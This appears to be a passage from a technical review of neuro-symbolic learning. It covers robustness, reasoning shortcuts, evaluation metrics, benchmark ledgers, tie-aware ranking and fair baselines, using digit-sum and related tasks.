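The counting task is the most informative of the three digit tasks because both systems were almost equally accurate on clean images. Scallop lost less than a third as much accuracy as the neural system under attack, and about half as much under corruption. On the sum of five digits, the neural system never learned the task, so its losses are weak evidence about robustness. Richards and colleagues attribute that failure partly to the small number of examples with very high or very low sums.

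Scallop's accuracy on sums of five digits fell by almost half when the digits were corrupted, even though its rule was perfect. Errors in reading the digits explain the drop. A reader that got 87% of corrupted digits right would get the sum right 76% of the time with two digits, 66% with three and 50% with five. Scallop's actual results were 79%, 63% and 50%.

The written rules did not help with photographs or leaves, where Scallop was less accurate to begin with. On Pathfinder, Richards and colleagues plotted the dots and connections that the network reported and found that it was using a shortcut: it encoded its answer by switching a single dot on or off in the same region of every image. Accuracy looked normal, but an attack removed nearly all of it. With more proofs, Scallop became slightly more accurate than the neural system on spoken words and had a smaller accuracy gap between well-represented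 and under-represented speakers, but it remained easier to attack.

The gains in data efficiency were similarly uneven. With 5% of the training data, Scallop got 92% of three-digit sums right and the neural system 18%. With 25% of the data, the figures were 96% and 93%. On the counting task with three images, the gap was two points with 5% of the data. On photographs, Scallop did worse than the neural system at every training set size, scoring 30% against 41% with the least data.

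Generalisation also depends on how the network learned its symbols. Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, compared networks trained through a written program with large pretrained models that read the symbols without further training. Adding 3% noise to images of handwritten formulas lowered accuracy by 21 percentage points for the trained networks and 6 for the pretrained models. On images of leaves, the drops were 11 and 6 points. Both kinds of model were used with the same written programs, so the difference came from how they read the symbols.

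### When the written rule is wrong

The photograph task also shows how a written rule can be wrong. Richards and colleagues wrote a table of 11 concepts, such as "has wheels" and "is a mammal", that distinguishes the ten classes. In the table, a deer differs from a horse only in having antlers. If the network correctly predicts no antlers for a female deer, the program answers "horse". To match the label, the network has to predict antlers that aren't there. The table also gives every aeroplane wheels, even those flying with their wheels retracted.

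Training through an imperfect rule can thus improve the answers while making the symbols less accurate. Stein and colleagues found this on the leaf task, where the program is a decision tree from a forestry database. The trained networks beat the pretrained models by 31 points. The researchers then asked people to judge leaves that Scallop had classified correctly and the pretrained model had not. A majority disagreed with Scallop's description of the leaf's edge in 59% of cases and of its shape in 60%. People could hardly agree with one another about texture, so the tree depends on a feature that they can't reliably see in these pictures. If a botanist corrected the tree, the trained network would probably do worse, because it has learned symbols that compensate for the old tree's errors.

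A similar problem affects CLUTRR, a test of kinship reasoning in which a system reads a short story and works out how two people are related. Stein and colleagues examined the questions that Scallop answered correctly but the pretrained model did not. Scallop's network had not extracted the correct facts for any of them. In one story, the pretrained model extracted the correct facts, but the program couldn't derive an answer from them. Scallop's network wrongly identified Benjamin as Timothy's son, which produced the right answer.

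Marra and colleagues add that a rule can be too strict as well as false, which forces solutions away from the data. Mistakes do less harm when the logic is one influence among several. *Learning for Long-Horizon Planning via Neuro-Symbolic Abductive Imitation* (2024) describes a robot learner that combines logical goals with imitation of examples. It still beat purely data-driven methods when only 75% of its symbols were right, although its performance fell as errors increased.

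### Learned rules beyond the training range

Learned rules can also generalise to larger cases, as the grid rules and Neural Logic Machines did. Several newer tests use CLUTRR, where systems train on stories with short chains of relations and are then tested on chains of up to ten. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) describes a trainable component that learns how relations combine from the answers alone. Given the relations as a graph, it answered correctly on every story with five to ten relations. Its only errors were on nine short stories for which the benchmark's own rules give two different answers.

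Reading the relations from the text is much harder. On stories with eight to ten relations, the component's accuracy was close to the 62% that another rule-learning method reached with a four-billion-parameter language model. With GPT-5.4, that method reached 75%. Hand-written rules combined with GPT-4o did better than the new component, as did frontier reasoning models. As in the digit tasks, the rules carried over to longer cases more easily than the reading did.

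CLUTRR tests a narrow kind of reasoning. *When No Paths Lead to Rome* (2025) points out that a system can solve it by following a single path between two people and combining the relations along the way. So a perfect score on longer paths doesn't show that the system can handle problems where several paths matter at once.

*Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (2026) tests learned rule circuits on structures with 500 objects. It uses only four such structures per training run, with an uneven mix of positive and negative cases, and warns against extrapolating from them. In its main experiment, the component that checks the learner's work already contains the target rule, so training finds a way to compute a rule that someone supplied.

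Sometimes the architecture has to guarantee generalisation. *Pretrain on Small Synthetic Data, Scale Large for Free* (2026) is about models that learn from many artificial problems how to propose rules for a new one. An earlier model of this kind lost accuracy on problems larger than those in training. The new model has the symmetries of logic built in, such as the fact that renaming the atoms shouldn't change the rule, and it stays accurate on problems far larger than those it was trained on.

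A control experiment can test whether a system has found a rule. In *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2026), a learned logic network scored 84% on a visual pattern task in the generalisation test, but only 24% when the experimenters chose the correct answer at random. The drop rules out accidental cues in the picture that mark the right answer. It doesn't rule out other shortcuts, because any system would fail when there is nothing to learn.

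A reader can check directly whether simple symbolic rules generalise. Sharifi and colleagues trained ANDRE on the numbers up to 31, and one rule it learned is that a number is odd if the number before it is not. This holds for every number. Scallop would reject the rule because it defines "odd" in terms of its own negation, but answer set programming accepts it. ANDRE's other two rules, that the number after zero is odd and that a number two above an odd number is odd, are enough by themselves to define the odd numbers and would run in both systems.

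### Domains whose rules nobody knows

Tests on addition and Sudoku favour written rules because everyone knows the rules. Nobody can write down which sequences of amino acids fold into a useful protein. Marra and colleagues describe systems that learn this from data by modelling how pairs of amino acids influence each other. Exact training would be too slow, so these systems use an approximation that scales to examples with several thousand interacting amino acids.

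Designers can also write down some requirements, such as the protein's electric charge or how often an amino acid may occur. Neural networks alone often fail to meet several of these at once. A solver can combine the written requirements with the learned model and search for a sequence that satisfies both. Designers can then change a requirement without retraining the model. There is no written rule to compare the learned model with, so they can only find out how far it generalises by testing new proteins.

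## How to evaluate systems that were given different knowledge

Protein designers have no written rule to check a learned model against. Benchmark tasks do have known rules, but the systems in one results table have often received different amounts of help. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, trained five models on digit sums in which the two digits are both even or both odd. They measured F1, here on a scale from 0 to 1, for the sums and for the digits:

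| Model | Help beyond the sum labels | F1, sums | F1, digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | Addition rule | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | Addition rule | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 100 examples with digit labels | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Plain neural network | None | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Network using CLIP | Pretrained image features | 0.62 | 0.04 |

A concept bottleneck model predicts concepts and passes them to a layer that learns the final answer. It read the digits best by a wide margin, but it was the only model trained on digit labels. DeepProbLog did best on the sums, but it was given the addition rule. Neither column shows which method learns more from the same information.

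### A ledger of supplied information

A simple remedy is to publish a ledger next to the scores. For each system, it lists the rules, predicates, template, truth functions, concept labels and pretrained networks that people supplied. For the digit-sum task, it looks like this:

| System | Rules | Predicates | Template | Truth functions | Concept labels | Pretrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
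| Convolutional network | None | None | None | None | None | None |
| DeepProbLog, NeurASP | Addition | Digits 0–9 | Not needed | Fixed by the language | None | None |
| Scallop, Logic Tensor Networks | Addition | Digits 0–9 | Not needed | Chosen by the user | None | None |
| NSIL | None | Digits 0–9, arithmetic operations | Search space of rules | Fixed by the language | None | None |
| Concept bottleneck model | None | Digits 0–9 | None | None | Some digits | None |
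| Prompted model with a program | Addition | Digits 0–9 | Not needed | Fixed by the language | None | Yes |

Each row of the ledger describes one experiment, so the same framework can need a different row in another experiment. Sinha and colleagues point out that DomiKnowS lets a user attach labels and a loss to every concept, so it might be trained on sum labels alone in one paper and on both sum and digit labels in another.

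The amount of knowledge each system was given also matters. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, supply the rules and a handful of labelled examples, which serve as prototypes for the concepts. The system in *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (2026) gets as little as 1% of the concept labels and no rules. It passes its predictions to Popper, the classical rule learner, which finds the rules from a few examples. A table that marked both systems "weakly supervised" would hide that only the second had to learn the logic.

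The ledger should also have separate lines for whether each object arrives in its own image, as in the usual digit-sum task, and whether the same network reads every image, since using the same network is enough to remove the shortcuts from the full task. It should also record the information that actually reached the network, because SATNet's digit labels leaked through an unmasked output.

### What a high score leaves open

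If the user wrote the rules, a high task score shows that the network's symbols satisfy those rules on the tested combinations. The symbols may still have the wrong meanings, so the evaluator should measure concept accuracy, then change the rules while keeping the same network. Bortolotti and colleagues did this with computer-generated traffic scenes, changing the driving rules to those for an ambulance. F1 for driving decisions fell from 0.80 to 0.62 for DeepProbLog and from 0.82 to 0.72 for Logic Tensor Networks. Both had concept scores below 0.5.

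The score of the network using CLIP fell only from 0.90 to 0.81, although the network has no written rule to replace. The ambulance rules differ from the ordinary ones only in emergencies, so a model that ignores the change can still get many scenes right. A changed-rule test should therefore also report the score a model would get by keeping the old rule. The new rule must also separate the concepts that the old one treats alike, or a network that confuses them will pass again.

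**Connectives in neurons.** A high score for a Logical Neural Network shows that its weights suit the task, but a separate check is needed to establish that each neuron still behaves as its connective. *Neuro-Symbolic Inductive Logic Programming with Logical Neural Networks* explains that the output of an "and" neuron never falls when an input rises, so only the extreme cases need checking. A neuron with *n* inputs has *n* + 1 such cases: one where all inputs are barely true, and one for each input where it is barely false and the others are fully true. Ten inputs therefore need 11 checks, compared with 1,024 rows in a full truth table. The tailored "and" neuron with weights of 1 and 0.25 fails one of its three checks. With a threshold of 0.7, inputs of 1 and 0.3 give 0.86, which counts as true, when the result should be at most 0.3.

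When a system learns its rules, the evaluator should extract definite rules, as in the discretisation test, and run them on symbolic inputs that training never used, preferably larger ones. Symbolic inputs keep perception errors out of the result. The evaluator should also repeat the training with several random seeds and report every run, because reporting only the best can make an unreliable method look dependable. A method that finds the right rules in only 10% of runs has a 65% chance of finding them at least once in ten runs. On the hardest version of the countries task, one neural theorem prover averaged 77 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 17, a spread that a single run would not show.

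When a language model writes the rules, a high score shows only that the program and the network's readings together produce the labels. The program therefore needs its own test on known symbols, against a reference program written by a person. For digit sums, the evaluator can run both programs on all 100 pairs of digits and compare all the answers each one gives for each pair. Checking only whether the right sum appears would miss a faulty rule that also adds each digit to itself.

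### Measures for concepts and rules

Concept accuracy is the share of concepts that the network predicts correctly. It can mislead when a concept is rare. If 2% of scenes contain a pedestrian, a network that never detects one is right about pedestrians in 98% of scenes. Its F1 for pedestrians would be 0, which is why studies of driving scenes usually report F1.

Task accuracy can't substitute for concept accuracy, and the gap between them depends on the label. Chen and colleagues tested their system on whether all shapes of the same kind in a picture had the same colour. With seven shapes, it answered 92% of the questions correctly with a concept accuracy of only 62%, because many misreadings leave a yes-or-no answer unchanged. When the task is to add digits, however, nearly every misread digit changes the sum.

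An evaluator can also measure accuracy after relabelling the network's outputs. The evaluator finds the one-to-one renaming that best fits a few labelled examples, then scores other examples under the new names. Marconato and colleagues warn that renaming can't recover concepts that the network has merged. If the network reads both 3 and 8 as 6, no renaming can get more than about 90% of ten equally common digits right.

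Which accuracy figure is relevant depends on what knowledge the system was given. If the user wrote the rules, they already name every symbol, so the relevant figure is accuracy without relabelling. If the system learned the rules as well as the symbols, the names are arbitrary, and accuracy after relabelling is fair as long as the evaluator also renames the symbols in the rules.

Concept collapse measures merging. For *m* possible concept values, of which the network uses *p*, it is

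$$\mathrm{Cls} = 1 - \frac{p}{m}.$$

DeepProbLog's collapse on the even-and-odd task was 0.61, so it used only about 40% of the available values. A network that swaps two digits has a collapse of 0 because it still uses all ten. A value counts as used even if the network predicts it only once in the whole test set, so a few stray predictions can lower the collapse.

All these measures need concept labels. When there are none, Marconato and colleagues suggest training several networks to high task accuracy and comparing their concepts. If the task has no shortcuts, networks that fit the task labels perfectly must learn the same concepts, so disagreement is a sign that the task may have shortcuts. Agreement doesn't rule out shortcuts, because all the networks may have learned the same one.

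The strictest measure for rules is logical equivalence. Two sets of rules are equivalent if they give the same answers on every possible input, even if their text differs, as with "A and B" and "B and A". With a finite number of true-or-false inputs, a solver can search for an input on which the two sets differ, and finding none proves them equivalent. No algorithm can decide equivalence for all recursive rules with variables, so evaluators compare what those rules derive on sample data. When a learned formula is not equivalent to the reference formula, precision and recall over the allowed assignments show whether it is too permissive or too strict.

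### Ranking with ties

For rule learners that complete knowledge bases, the usual metric is the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the right answer. Candidates often tie, particularly in rule-based systems, where candidates derived by the same rules get the same score.

*A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (Sun, Vashishth and colleagues, 2019) found that most of the apparent progress of some neural systems came from how the evaluation handled ties. For one query, 8,520 of 14,541 wrong candidates had the same score as the right answer. In two of the systems, about 90% of the neurons returned 0, so the systems could hardly tell many candidates apart. The evaluation code ranked the right answer ahead of every candidate it tied with, so a system that gave every candidate the same score would get a perfect result.

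Sun and colleagues reran the systems with the right answer placed first, at random or last among its ties. The scores are on the 0-to-100 scale used earlier:

| System | Originally reported | First | Random | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RotatE | 33.8 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.6 |
| ConvKB | 39.6 | 40.7 | 24.3 | 13.0 |
| CapsE | 52.3 | 51.1 | 15.0 | 13.4 |
| KBAT | 51.8 | 15.7 | 15.7 | 15.7 |

RotatE rarely produces ties, so the convention made no difference. KBAT's drop came instead from a bug that leaked test facts into training. Sun and colleagues recommend placing the correct answer at random among ties, because a user who faces several equally good candidates can only pick one at random.

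*Neuro-Symbolic Inductive Logic Programming with Logical Neural Networks* follows this advice but replaces the random draw with its average. If *n* candidates score higher than the right answer and *m* candidates, including the right one, share its score, the reciprocal rank is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{r=n+1}^{n+m}\frac{1}{r}.$$

If two candidates score above the right answer and it is in a three-way tie, averaging the reciprocal ranks of the tied positions gives (1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) / 3, or 0.26. Placing the right answer first in the tie would give 0.33, and placing it last would give 0.20. But for the two larger knowledge bases, the paper copied RNNLogic's scores from the RNNLogic publication, so the narrow lead on them may partly reflect a different procedure.

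Ranking the right answer against a small sample of wrong candidates also inflates the score. Suppose 299 of 14,540 wrong candidates score higher than the right answer, which puts it in 300th place. A random sample of 50 would contain about one of those 299, so the right answer would usually come first or second. *Reevaluation of Inductive Link Prediction* (2024) found that this procedure, then standard for tests on unfamiliar entities, gives misleading results, and that a baseline built to expose the flaw beat many published methods under it. *Model Graph Inductive Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026) still ranks each answer against 50 random candidates. It averages over five samples, which makes the score more stable but no less inflated.

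### What rsbench adds

The benchmark suite rsbench, by Bortolotti and colleagues, contains eight tasks in which reasoning shortcuts are possible. Three involve arithmetic with handwritten digits, three involve logical patterns in bits or shapes, and two involve driving. Each task comes with its rules in a standard file format. All but one also have a generator, so an evaluator can choose which combinations appear in training and create test sets with different ones.

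The suite also includes countrss, a program that counts, before training, the readings that fit a task's labels. For three bits, when the data cover every combination, it finds 6 readings for "and" and 24 for XOR, including the correct one in each case. The 6 readings are the possible orders of the bits. XOR has 4 times as many because each order fits with no bits flipped or with any two flipped. With a single training example, the count for XOR rises to 192.

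The solver by Takemura and colleagues, which extends the suite, checks whether any alternative reading exists. countrss lists every combination of true concepts, which is impossible for a task with 387 million combinations, while the solver works from a small set of constraints. On the even-and-odd sums, the solver found 35 alternative readings, but only one if the network must use each digit name exactly once. Counts are therefore comparable only when the same kinds of reading are allowed.

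Chen and colleagues used the rsbench generators to vary the number of objects in a picture, and Andolfi and Giunchiglia tested their prototypes on three rsbench tasks. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) uses two of the restricted digit tasks, along with the full digit-sum task, which has no shortcuts, as a control. The control is useful because a remedy for shortcuts should help on the restricted tasks without lowering the score on the full one.

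### Fair baselines

A neural network that has to learn addition is a weak baseline for a system that was given the rule. It is fairer to give the network the same information in another form, and for digit sums there are at least three ways to do this.

The evaluator can state the rule in words. Chen and colleagues compared two systems that used the same seven-billion-parameter model to read the picture. In one, a language model of the same size received the readings and the rule in English. In the other, a circuit applied the rule:

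| Task and number of digits | Rule in words | Rule as a circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, 3 | 50.2 | 54.6 |
| Addition, 7 | 30.7 | 52.1 |
| XOR, 3 | 51.1 | 97.4 |
| XOR, 7 | 50.5 | 60.3 |

Both systems had the same rule and almost the same concept accuracy, so the gap comes from how reliably each applied the rule. The language model did no better than guessing on XOR. Much stronger language models exist now, so a current comparison should use one.

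The evaluator can also turn the rule into training data by generating all 100 pairs of digits with their sums and training the upper part of the network on them before using any images. The third option is a fixed layer that takes the two lists of digit scores and, for each possible sum, adds up the products of the scores for every pair of digits with that sum. This layer performs the same calculation as DeepProbLog's circuit and gives the same gradient. On this task, DeepProbLog's advantage over a neural network given the same knowledge is therefore convenience, because it builds the layer from two lines of rules. The advantage grows when the rules are too complicated to turn into a layer by hand.

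If concept labels are also available, the clearest design runs each experiment in four versions: with rules and labels, with rules only, with labels only, and with neither. All four should use the same image network and the same tuning effort. This design would have separated the effects that the table at the start of this section mixes.

### Do digit sums still tell systems apart?

When each number has one digit and training data is plentiful, the rule hardly helps. In the robustness study by Richards and colleagues, Scallop led a neural network without the rule by only 0.2 points, so the remaining differences between systems mostly come from the image network. On sums of five digits, the best trained system that Stein and colleagues tested in 2025 led the best prompted pretrained model by 11 points, and the lead shrank as the prompted models grew.

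The name "MNIST addition" can refer to different datasets. DeepProbLog trained on 30,000 pairs, while the work on conformal sets used 54,000 for training and 6,000 for validation. Those 60,000 pairs must reuse some images, because they need 120,000 and MNIST has only 70,000. For longer numbers, *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that no standard dataset exists. Its generator uses every training image once, which yields 30,000 examples with one-digit numbers but only 2,000 with 15-digit numbers. A drop in accuracy on the 15-digit task could therefore come from the length, the smaller training set or both.

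Digit sums remain useful for measuring how inference time grows and how much a written rule helps when data are scarce. Researchers can also make the images harder without changing the logic, as *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2025) does by replacing the handwritten digits with Japanese characters, photographs and house numbers. If one network reads each image separately and training covers all the pairs, the task has no shortcuts, so none of these versions can test resistance to them.

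### A hypothetical audit

The following example is invented. A supplier offers a system that reads two handwritten bits and reports their XOR with 99% accuracy on new images. According to the ledger, the user wrote the XOR rule, one network reads both images, and there were no bit labels. Unknown to the supplier, the network reads 99.5% of images as the opposite bit, which fits the labels because flipping both bits leaves their XOR unchanged. An auditor with some labelled images runs these tests, using equal numbers of the four possible pairs:

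| Test | Result | Reveals the flip? |
|---|---|---|
| XOR of two new bits | 99% | No |
| XOR of four bits | 98% | No |
| XOR of three bits | 1.5% | Yes |
| Concept collapse | 0 | No |
| Bit accuracy after relabelling | 99.5% | No |
| Bit accuracy without relabelling | 0.5% | Yes |
| New rule, "both bits are 1" | 50% | Yes |

Bit accuracy without relabelling is the most direct test, and it needs only a few labelled images. The test on longer inputs works only if the number of bits is odd, so an auditor who tested four bits would have approved the system. The result for the new rule is worse than it looks, because always answering "no" would score 75%.

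An auditor without bit labels could train ten networks from different random starts. If each were equally likely to learn either reading, the chance that all ten agreed would be 1 in 512.

The high relabelled accuracy is still useful because it shows that the network separates 0s from 1s cleanly and has only swapped their labels. The auditor can exchange the two outputs without retraining, which leaves the XOR score at 99% and raises the score for "both bits are 1" from 50% to 99.5%.
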